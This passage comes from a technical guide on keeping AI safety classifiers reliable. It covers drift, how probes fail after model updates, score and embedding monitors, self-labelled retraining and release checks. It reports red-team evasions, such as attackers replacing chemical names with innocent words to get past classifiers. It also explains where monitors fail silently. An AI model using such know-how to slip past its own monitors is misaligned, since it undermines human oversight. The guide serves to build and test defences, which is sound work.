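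Privacy protections can also hide rare harms. Clio normally discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and a language model removes any group whose description contains private information. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off both protections and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. Even the normal protections may be too weak. Annamalai and colleagues extracted medical details from up to 65% of the synthetic chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio, and argue that such systems need formal privacy guarantees.

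How much disturbing material reviewers see depends on how the builder draws the sample. A random sample of unflagged prompts contains very little, but 40% of the texts that Markov and colleagues selected were undesired. Dobi and colleagues use a language model for most of the labelling and reserve human review for trained staff who get wellbeing support. If a language model first labels the 100,000 prompts in the example, people need to read only the 130 it marks as harmful and a small random sample of the rest.

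## Noticing that the reference is out of date

Reference data stay fixed once collected, while the service keeps changing. This growing mismatch, called reference drift, has four causes that need different responses.

Harmless traffic can change. If a bank adds a feature for reporting suspicious texts, its chatbot will receive many harmless messages that quote scams, and its detector may flag them. The operator then needs a new calibration set and threshold.

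Harmful requests can change too. Scammers may move from impersonating banks to posting fake job offers, and the detector will then miss more of their requests until the builder adds examples of the new scam to the scoring reference.

The policy can change while the texts stay the same. If a games platform bans requests for donations, someone has to relabel every stored donation request labeled "harmless". An operator who installs a new version of a guard model may get a new policy with it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, left successive versions of Llama Guard out of their main comparison of old and new models because the list of hazards differed between versions.

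Finally, the monitored model can change while the detector stays the same. Probes and many nearest-neighbour detectors work on a model's activations, and updating the model changes the activations that the same text produces. The texts and labels in the reference may still be good, but the builder has to run the texts through the new model and refit or recalibrate the detector.

### When the model changes under the detector

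In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied how model changes affect a simple classifier. They trained it to recognise toxic comments from embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text, then altered the embeddings without changing the classifier. Its AUROC fell from about 0.85 to chance level, but its mean confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answers, fell only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with high confidence. Luo and colleagues cite this as an example of silent failure, because an operator who watched only average confidence would have seen a modest drop.

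However, Sahoo and colleagues simulated model updates by distorting the embeddings, mainly with random noise, and they acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. They equate the noise with a turn of about 1°, but their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of an embedding's 896 numbers. This shifts an embedding of length 1 by about 0.6 (0.02 × √896), which turns it by about 31°. They also report near-chance results after adding the same vector to every embedding. This is hard to explain, because it should raise or lower all scores by nearly the same amount and barely affect their ranking. The study is good evidence that confidence can stay high while a classifier fails, but it doesn't show how often updates cause such failures.

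In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two chat models, then kept the probes fixed and measured them again after real changes to the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by five points or more in about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, did so in 43% to 54% of cases. Across all changes, AUROC fell by at least five points in 57% of cases for probes for personal information, 36% for probes for harmful requests, and 8% for probes that separate XSTest's safe and unsafe questions. In a smaller check, probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The updates had therefore mostly moved the information about harm to a different direction in the activations.

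A model update, like a change in traffic, can make the threshold unsuitable while barely changing AUROC. Shire and Kim trained linear probes on one version of a model, set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied both unchanged to the next version. In 18 tests on public models, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006.

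Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions raised the false-positive rate the most, from 1.0% to 15.1%. Detection also rose, from 40% to 79%, so an operator who tracked only detection would have thought the update was an improvement. Between two later versions of Mistral-7B, detection fell from 74% to 37%.

Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so 1% of them exceed it. If an update raises every score by half a standard deviation, the same threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless scores exceed it. AUROC doesn't change, because harmful scores rise by the same amount.

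An operator can check for this without new labels by running the stored harmless calibration prompts through the updated model and counting how many score above the old threshold. Because the prompts haven't changed, any change in their scores comes from the model. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 94% of the cases in which the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC flagged 2%. The count wrongly flagged 11% of the other cases. The operator should also rescore stored harmful prompts, since harmless ones can't show how far the detection rate has fallen.

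### A monitor for live scores

Stored prompts cannot reveal a change in traffic. For that, an operator can compare the detector's recent scores with its earlier ones, again without labels:

1. Freeze a reference window containing the scores of w inputs from a period when the detector worked well.
2. Keep the scores of the latest w inputs in a sliding window. Each new score replaces the oldest.
3. For every value x, calculate the share of scores at or below x in each window. These shares form the two cumulative distributions, F_ref(x) and F_new(x).
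4. Find the largest gap between them, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic:

D = the largest value of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)| over all x

5. Raise an alarm if D exceeds a limit chosen beforehand.

For example, let w be 5 and let the reference scores be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. All five are at or below 0.5, and in this example the largest gap always occurs there.

| Sliding window, oldest score first | Share at or below 0.5 | D |
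|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 4/5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 3/5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 2/5 | 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 1/5 | 0.8 |

With a limit of 0.7, the monitor raises an alarm in the last row. But windows of five are too small in practice. Two random samples of five from the same source differ by at least 0.8 about 8% of the time, and the monitor makes a new comparison with every input, so it would soon raise a false alarm.

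To choose the limit, the operator can run the monitor on many simulated streams of harmless inputs in which nothing changes, record the largest D in each stream, and pick a limit that few of these maxima exceed. Each stream should last as long as the period over which the operator wants few false alarms, because a large D is more likely to occur in a longer stream.

### How well the monitor works

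*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this monitor on four detectors: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and two smaller classifiers based on DeBERTa. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish or public jailbreaks. The monitor used the first 100 or 200 scores as its fixed reference. Leong set the limit at the 97th percentile of the maxima from 50 harmless streams.

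A test counted as a success if the monitor raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a separate harmless stream. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 tests (86.8%). It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 changed streams, so every failure was due to a false alarm. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 inputs after the change. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 24 inputs for one DeBERTa classifier on public jailbreaks to 94 for Llama Guard on Singlish.

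Between 2% and 9.5% of the harmless streams set off an alarm, depending on the detector. Each stream had only 500 prompts. A service with 100,000 inputs a day handles 200 times as many, so at the same rates it would have roughly 4 to 19 false alarms a day. It would therefore need a limit simulated over longer streams. Fifty streams are also few for setting a limit, because the 97th percentile then depends almost entirely on the two largest maxima.

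Leong stresses that the tests measure how well a constructed change in scores is detected, not whether the detector has become less accurate. All the inputs before the change were harmless, and nearly all those after it were harmful. A perfect detector, scoring every harmless prompt 0 and every harmful one 1, would produce the largest possible gap and set off the alarm without making any mistakes. A new attack that scores like harmless text would leave D unchanged even though the detector missed every case.

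Some of the test data also contained less harm than intended. For one kind of change, Leong hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the program cut each text to 1,000 characters, leaving only the harmless part in 200 of the 300. The monitor still raised alarms, which confirms that it responds to unfamiliar scores, whatever their cause.

Shire and Kim found the same weakness when they used the KS statistic to compare stored prompts before and after model updates. The statistic flagged 97% of the updates that had doubled or halved the false-positive rate, but it also flagged 46% of the others. Counting prompts above the threshold produced far fewer false alarms, because it measures only the part of the distribution that affects decisions.

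Like the two-sample test, a score monitor is poor at detecting rare new kinds of harm. If harmful requests make up 0.1% of inputs, replacing all of them with a new attack can change the true cumulative distribution by at most 0.001. In one of Leong's experiments, the limit for D was 0.292, so the new attack would have to make up more than a quarter of the window before the monitor was likely to react.

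A cumulative-sum monitor, which adds up small deviations over a long period, can find changes that affect a smaller share of inputs. In Leong's simulation, it detected a change affecting 4% of inputs at least 80% of the time, after about 930 inputs, while the KS monitor needed the change to affect 20%. But two runs of the cumulative-sum method on mixed traffic gave contradictory false-alarm rates, so its reliability is uncertain. Even 4% is far above the usual share of harmful requests, and labelled samples remain the main way to find new misses.

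### The frozen window is reference data too

The monitor compares new scores with a frozen window of earlier scores, which can be unrepresentative or out of date, just like the detector's own references. Leong set the limit using harmless prompts from one dataset, then ran the monitor for one of the DeBERTa classifiers on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixture lowered it to 2.6%.

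These prompts came from datasets chosen to imitate production traffic, but live traffic may be even harder. Leong removed prompts that the classifier scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative writing prompts, and a service whose users write fiction would have to handle those too.

The size of the frozen window also affects whether a monitor detects a change. When Leong gradually mixed in paraphrased harmful requests until they made up 30% of a stream, a monitor with 100 reference scores detected the change in 4 of 10 streams. A monitor with 500 detected it in all 10. The larger reference was less affected by chance, so the limit could fall from 0.292 to 0.187.

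For long deployments, Leong recommends a rolling reference window, which the operator regularly updates with recent scores. This reduces alarms about harmless changes that have become normal, but it can hide a slow decline, since each month may look much like the one before. An operator can catch such a decline by also comparing current scores with an older fixed window. Where privacy rules allow, it's best to store the prompts behind each window, because old scores are no longer comparable after a model update, and recomputing them requires the prompts.

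### What comparing embeddings adds

Two very different prompts can have the same score. A request for a cake recipe and a question about tax may both score 0.02, so a score monitor would not notice if one replaced the other. An embedding monitor can, because it compares the representations of the texts. A common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the reference window + average similarity within the new window − 2 × average similarity between the windows

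If prompts have an average similarity of 0.8 within each of two windows and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the average between the windows is also 0.8, MMD² is 0.

Leong's embedding monitor detected the change in all 120 streams tested, always at the first full window of 100 changed inputs. The test included no windows that mixed old and new inputs, so this delay is not comparable with the score monitor's. The monitor raised false alarms on 0% to 10% of harmless windows, depending on the detector, but these rates are imprecise because each is based on only 30 windows. An embedding alarm can warn an operator that users have started asking about something new, even before scores change, but someone still has to read a sample of the new prompts to find out whether the change matters.

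### Why reweighting the calibration set failed

After an alarm, an operator might reweight the old calibration set instead of collecting a new one. Each example's weight is its kind's share of new traffic divided by that kind's share of old traffic. If coding questions rise from 10% to 30% of harmless traffic, each coding question gets a weight of 3 and every other prompt a weight of 0.78 (70%/90%). The operator then sets τ so that prompts scoring above it have a share α of the total weight. Reweighting cannot work for a new kind of prompt that has no examples in the calibration set.

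The right weights are unknown in practice, so Leong estimated them with a classifier trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, as in the two-sample test. If the classifier scores an old example as three times as likely to be new as old, the example gets a weight of 3. Leong kept all weights between 0.1 and 10 to avoid extreme values.

Reweighting had almost no effect for three of the four detectors; the exception was one of the DeBERTa classifiers. The embeddings had between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, but there were only 300 calibration examples, so the classifier used to tell old examples from new ones could separate them perfectly. It classified every calibration example as old with certainty. All 300 therefore received the same minimum weight of 0.1, which is equivalent to no reweighting.

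Leong confirmed part of this explanation by splitting harmless examples for one of the three detectors into two random groups. The classifier told the groups apart with 94% accuracy on its training examples, but its AUROC on new ones was only 0.53, so it had memorised the training examples.

The failure is easy to overlook because a standard diagnostic, the effective sample size, looks good. It is calculated as (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), and was about 300 out of a possible 300. A high value normally means that the result doesn't depend on just a few examples, but here it was high because the weights were identical.

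Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce each embedding to the combinations of its numbers that vary most. With 32 dimensions, the classifier could no longer separate the groups perfectly, and the weights began to differ. Leong measured the effect on a rule that returns a set of possible labels (harmful, harmless, both or neither). The target was for the set to contain the correct label for 90% of inputs. On public jailbreaks, this share, called coverage, rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 dimensions, the weights became identical again for both detectors.

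These gains are weaker evidence than they appear. Leong measured them on only one of the five kinds of change. All the calibration examples were harmless and all the later ones were harmful, so the weights could not reflect how harmful prompts score. Leong also didn't record how often the rule returned both labels, and a rule that always returned both would have 100% coverage but be useless. A fresh sample of harmless traffic is a much safer basis for a new threshold.

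### Finding out what changed

An operator can separate the causes by holding one thing fixed at a time. If stored prompts get different scores when rerun, the model or detector has changed. If they keep their scores but scores on live traffic change, the traffic has changed, and a labelled sample will show whether the harmless or the harmful part changed. If annotators now give stored prompts different labels, the policy or their understanding of it has changed. Several changes can happen at once, so an operator who finds one should still run the other checks.

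| What changed | Signal that shows it | What may still look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | Live scores or embeddings move while stored prompts keep their scores; labelled harmless traffic has a false-positive rate far from the target | AUROC; results on the old test list |
| Harmful requests | Labelled samples of unflagged traffic contain more misses or new kinds of harm | Live score distribution; overall flag rate; false-positive rate |
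| Policy or meaning of a label | People relabel stored examples under the current policy and disagree with the old labels | All scores and embeddings; test results based on the old labels |
| Monitored model or embedding | The same stored prompts get different scores; more or fewer harmless ones exceed τ, or fewer harmful ones do | AUROC; average confidence |

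## Updating the reference and releasing a new version

Once an operator knows what has changed, they can update a detector in four ways: move the threshold, add stored examples, retrain, or rewrite the policy given to a prompted classifier. The table roughly compares their speed, costs and risks.

| Update | Usual time | Main cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Minutes | A recent sample of harmless traffic | Fewer misses mean more false alarms; no help with attacks that score like harmless text |
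| Add stored examples | Minutes to hours | Finding and labelling the examples | Detection of other attack families may fall |
| Retrain | Hours to weeks | Labelled data and computing power | Scores and errors can change in every category |
| Rewrite the policy | Minutes | Testing the new wording; more computing per verdict | The model may not apply the new text |

### Adding examples and retraining

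*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a moderation system at Meta that gives a language model access to a library of labelled examples. Staff can add examples to deal with a new harm immediately, without the expense of retraining. Performance improved as the library grew.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) automates additions to the reference library. Every week or month, the system searches for new public jailbreak datasets, copies prompts from them by matching field names, and summarises new research papers as descriptions of attack strategies. Without human review, mislabelled prompts can enter the library as quickly as correctly labelled ones. *Case as Judge* (2026) gives each stored example its own similarity threshold, which a new input must reach before that example counts, and this should limit the damage from a bad example.

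Retraining can also be fairly quick. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that a guard took 2 to 38 training updates, with a median of 2, to reach its best detection rate on a new attack, and kept its performance on familiar data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a production guard that was updated six times, each time after the operator confirmed a new kind of jailbreak or a harm category that the guard did not cover. The current guard also helps filter the training data for its successor, so some of its blind spots may persist.

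Sometimes adding new examples to the reference data is not enough, and the classifier itself has to change. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past separate classifiers for prompts and replies by having the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words. The reply then looked harmless without the prompt. Anthropic responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and reply together.

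Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one. At the old rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, and they would have found two or fewer by chance about one time in five. The case for the new design is stronger than these counts alone suggest.

### Rewriting the policy

After editing the constitution behind Anthropic's classifiers, the builder has to generate new training data and retrain. With a prompted classifier, an edited policy takes effect immediately. OpenAI uses an internal prompted classifier, Safety Reasoner, to adjust its policies after a launch, often starting with stricter rules and revising them as the company learns more about the risks. In some recent launches, this kind of safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing power.

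A new policy takes effect quickly, but the model may apply it badly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 46.3% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. A model's accuracy on each policy can be much higher than its score on this test. For example, with five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%.

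Complicated policies are much harder for models to apply. In *SafePyramid*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every rule that a conversation broke. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model gave exactly the right list in 38.6% of cases when the rules were independent, but in only 2.0% when some rules created exceptions or extra conditions. When it judged one rule at a time, with the relevant context arranged for it, it got 42.3% of the complicated cases right. An operator with such a policy should consider a separate check for each rule, although this costs more to run.

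A model may also fail to apply an edit to the reference. *LPG* (2026) tested this by deleting the rule that each unsafe item broke, so that "safe" became the correct answer. Qwen3-4B, a general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built for custom policies, did so in only 36%. Builders can easily repeat this test whenever they remove a rule.

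Even changing a policy's format can affect a detector's accuracy. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which concerns leaks of confidential data through coding assistants, compared two versions of the same policy on 927 prompts. The model classified 96.8% correctly with the policy in plain language and 90.7% with it in JSON, a structured data format. A rewritten policy therefore needs the same release tests as a retrained classifier.

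### Retraining on a detector's own labels

Retraining needs labels, which are expensive if people have to supply them every week. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a detector can supply its own labels, using a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten a day to simulate what attackers might have used. They favoured templates with many votes to represent novices, or templates with rapidly rising votes to represent experienced users. Another 900 come from online forums. The researchers added a harmful request to each template that lacked one. The harmless prompts come from WildChat.

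Researchers trained a detector based on Llama-3.2-3B on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. In a self-labelled version, the detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers added them to the training data as if the labels were correct. They then trained the next week's detector on all the data collected so far.

| Training | Missed at 1% false positives | Missed at 0.1% false positives |
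|---|---|---|
| First month only | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on human labels | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Self-labelling, in which the detector adds the attacks it catches to its reference, worked as well as having humans label every prompt. It can follow attacks that change gradually. In a simplified example, prompts lie on a line and the detector flags anything within 10 units of a known attack. The only known attack is at 50, and attackers move 5 units a week. In the first week, the detector catches the attack at 55 and adds it to the reference, so it can now catch attacks up to 65. Each later catch extends that limit by another 5 units. Without these updates, the detector would catch nothing beyond 60.

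If the builder retrains only every four weeks, the attack has reached 70 by the first update. The detector has caught the versions at 55 and 60 but labelled those at 65 and 70 harmless. A completely new technique at 90 would also be too far from any known attack, so the detector would label it harmless and the next version would learn to let it through. This is worse than the feedback loop described earlier, in which missed attacks were merely absent from the harmful examples. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detection, calls the effect self-poisoning.

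Piet and colleagues' other experiments fit this explanation. When they started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly self-labelling and 0.2% with human labels, at a false-positive rate of 0.3%. With self-labelling every two months, it missed 4.5%, the same as with no retraining. At a false-positive rate of 1%, all the self-labelled versions that started from one week of labels did worse than the unchanged detector.

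Retraining on less data to save computing power also backfired. In the version that started with a month of labels, Piet and colleagues retrained the detector on only the half of the data it was least certain about. Misses at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 0.2% to 2.2%, slightly more than with no retraining. The detector probably mislabels uncertain prompts most often, so selecting them raises the share of wrong labels in the training data. The researchers ran each of these additional experiments only once, so small differences may be due to chance.

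### How far the result carries over

The data are nearly three years old and cover only single-message jailbreaks that people wrote and could reuse with any harmful request. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the detector. An attacker who knew about it could look for wordings that it labels harmless, and each success would enter the training data with the wrong label.

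The dataset may also make drift look easier to follow than it is. The 76 templates are each used with different requests, about 40 times on average, so a detector that recognises one use of a template will probably recognise the rest. Nearly all the jailbreaks also come from different sources from the harmless prompts, so the detector may have partly learned to recognise the source. Fomin's results suggest this is possible.

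Attacks make up a much smaller share of real traffic than of this dataset. Here, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate would mislabel about 20 harmless prompts, compared with almost 3,900 real jailbreaks. But if a service receives 100,000 prompts a week, of which 100 are jailbreaks, the same detector would add about 100 harmless prompts to roughly 100 real attacks, so about half of the new "harmful" examples would be mislabeled. Before retraining, an operator should have people check at least the flagged prompts and a random sample of the others.

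Operators also need a way to stop automatic retraining. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes an alarm that triggers when the activations of incoming attacks no longer resemble those from known sources. After an alarm, an operator could pause self-labelling until someone has labelled a sample.

### Recognising a jailbreak by its effect

To find new techniques, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a prompt does. It works in three steps:

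1. Check the chatbot's reply with OpenAI's moderation tool, and continue only if the tool marks it as harmful.
2. Use a language model to separate the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request inside it.
3. Put ten other harmful requests in place of the original, each about a different type of harm, and send the results to Mistral-7B. If the replies contain at least five types of harm, classify the prompt as a jailbreak.

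Counting types of harm separates reusable jailbreaks from other harmful prompts. A long violent story may produce ten violent replies whatever requests the detector inserts, but those replies count as only one type of harm.

This detector caught 95.9% of jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught only 81.5% of all attempts, because it skips those that failed. It was therefore worse than the self-labelled detector on familiar attacks, but much better on two automated attacks that were not in the dataset. It caught 51% of AutoDAN prompts that produced harmful replies, compared with 10% for the self-labelled detector. For GCG, which adds a computer-generated string to the request, the figures were 79% and 14%.

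The second detector also found about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-labelled one had missed. Combining the two detectors raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. The gain was small because the dataset contains few new techniques.

The method is too slow to block a request before the model answers, and it needs at least ten extra model calls for every suspicious prompt. It also depends on the moderation tool, which has its own scoring reference and may miss a new kind of harm. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to find candidate attacks for human analysts, who can then add the confirmed ones to the main detector's training data.

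### Keeping the meaning of a score

Retraining usually changes a detector's scores. If one team blocks prompts above 0.8 and another reviews those above 0.6, a new version can disrupt both without warning. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that gives each published score a fixed false-positive rate.

For every new version, the builder scores a large set of harmless inputs and finds the raw score above which each chosen share of them falls, such as 1% or 0.1%. The builder then converts raw scores to a fixed scale, on which 0.30 always means a 1% false-positive rate and 0.50 always means 0.1%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 harmless prompts score above 0.82 in the old version and above 0.64 in the new one. Both raw scores become 0.50, so other teams can keep their thresholds.

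Berlin tested the method on card payments, fitting the scale to 59,706 legitimate transactions and checking it on another 139,315. The last column shows the typical size of the error that sampling alone would produce, calculated from these sample sizes.

| Published score | Target rate | Measured rate | Relative error | Typical error from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
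| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.5% | 15% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% | 7.2% | 49% |

The measured errors are smaller than a builder should expect, especially at the lowest rates. At 0.01%, only 13 legitimate transactions exceeded the threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.005% to 0.016%. Berlin calculates that keeping a 0.1% rate within a quarter of its target requires about 64,000 harmless inputs.

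Berlin tested one model on one random split, not a series of retrained models on changing traffic. The method assumes that harmless inputs change slowly, but in Hakim and colleagues' phishing study, a change in legitimate mail caused most of the false alarms. Each release therefore needs recent harmless data for the scale.

A new version may flag different inputs even if its false-positive rate stays the same. A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flips in many updates of general language models, and more of them when the overall improvement was small. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) adds that a new model may still classify an input correctly but become easier to fool with a slightly altered copy. Builders should therefore rerun both their stored test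 prompts and their attacks on the new version.

### A release procedure

The following procedure applies to all four kinds of update, although a small change of threshold may not need every step.

1. **Keep a frozen core set.** Store labelled prompts from every harm category and attack family, along with harmless look-alikes, and never train on them. Running each version on the same prompts makes the results comparable. If the policy changes, relabel the set and rerun the old version too.
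2. **Maintain a rolling set of current harms.** Fill it with recent misses, new attacks from red-teamers and prompts based on expert reports. Test both versions on each new batch before adding it to the scoring reference, then replace it in the rolling set with newer prompts.
3. **Remove overlap between the reference and the tests.** Look for exact copies, close paraphrases and shared templates. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, removing exact copies alone would leave the same template on both sides with a different request inside. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their classifiers only on attacks by red-teamers whose work they had never used for training.
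4. **Recalibrate.** Set the new threshold on recent harmless traffic, and check the false-positive rate on a separate sample.
5. **Apply a limit to each category.** Decide before the test how much detection any category may lose, with stricter limits for more serious harms. Compare the two versions at the same false-positive rate.
6. **Run a silent trial.** Let the new version score live traffic while the old one continues to make the decisions.
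7. **Prepare a rollback.** Keep the old detector, its threshold and its reference data ready for use, and write down which results would trigger a return to them. A probe can only go back together with the version of the monitored model it was built for.

The silent trial can reveal problems that tests on stored prompts miss. Cunningham and colleagues set two detectors to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. In production, one refused 0.073% of traffic and the other 0.038%, nearly a twofold difference. They ran their final system silently for a month.

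Reviewers can learn most from the prompts on which the two versions disagree. Suppose each version flags 1,000 of 100,000 prompts, with 700 flagged by both. Reviewers read the 600 that only one version flagged and find 40 harmful prompts that only the new version flagged and 10 that only the old one flagged. The new version caught 30 more harmful prompts. Harm that both versions missed doesn't affect this difference, so nobody has to estimate it. However, a silent trial cannot show how attackers will respond once the new version starts blocking their prompts.

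### A release that fails one limit

A company adds fraud examples to its detector, retrains it and recalibrates it to the same 1% false-positive rate. The core set has 200 prompts in each of four categories, and the company allows no category to lose more than three percentage points.

| Category | Old version caught | New version caught | Change in points | Within limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 120 (60%) | 170 (85%) | +25 | yes |
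| Malware | 170 (85%) | 176 (88%) | +3 | yes |
| Hate speech | 184 (92%) | 186 (93%) | +1 | yes |
| Self-harm | 180 (90%) | 162 (81%) | −9 | no |
| All | 654 (81.75%) | 694 (86.75%) | +5 | |

Average detection rises by five points, but the release fails because self-harm detection falls by more than the limit. To see whether chance could explain the loss, the builder compares the two versions prompt by prompt. The new version misses 24 self-harm prompts that the old one caught and catches 6 that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 700 tests. The 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from about 4 to 14 points, so even its lower end is above the limit.

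The builder reads the 24 prompts and finds that most ask for information on behalf of a friend. The new reference data contain many harmless questions from bank customers about a friend's suspicious message, so the detector may have learned to treat this wording as harmless. Adding self-harm requests with the same wording might fix this. The builder then has to test the repaired version on new self-harm prompts, because the 24 failures influenced its training data.

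If the fraud problem is urgent, the company could keep the old version for self-harm and use the new one for fraud. It would then have to divide the false-alarm allowance between the two versions.

Such limits are hard to enforce for small categories. If the two versions disagree on 15% of prompts, as they do here for self-harm, measuring the change to within three points takes about 640 prompts. RobloxGuard-Eval has five examples of cheating and scams, so one extra miss would lower detection by 20 points. The builder can collect more examples or combine closely related categories, but should not report that a category passed if the test was too small to tell.

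### The version record

A version record lets a later builder reconstruct the detector and tells a buyer where it may fail. It should link to the exact lists of reference examples and state any random seed. An entry for the repaired release might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Reason for the update | Reviewers found missed fraud requests in August; the first candidate failed the self-harm limit |
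| Sources | 50% generated from the policy, 30% public datasets, 20% reviewed traffic; names and versions attached |
| Dates | Public data from 2023 to 2025; traffic from March to August 2026; policy of 1 August 2026 |
| Category shares | Harmful examples: fraud 35%, malware 25%, hate speech 20%, self-harm 20%; the harmful traffic sample has 50% fraud |
| Labellers | Three policy specialists for traffic, with two required to agree; a language model for generated text, with its error rates on a human-labelled sample |
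| Calibration data | 10,000 harmless prompts from September 2026, no more than five per user; target 1%, measured 1.1% on a separate sample |
| Tests | Number of prompts, detection rate and negative flips for each category; results of the silent trial |
| Known gaps | No attacks spread over several messages; few prompts in languages other than English; romance scams tested on only 30 prompts |

Nandwana and colleagues publish some of this information for RobloxGuard-Eval. Three policy experts labelled each response, and at least two had to agree. The paper also gives the number of examples in each category, so readers can see which categories have too few to support any claim.
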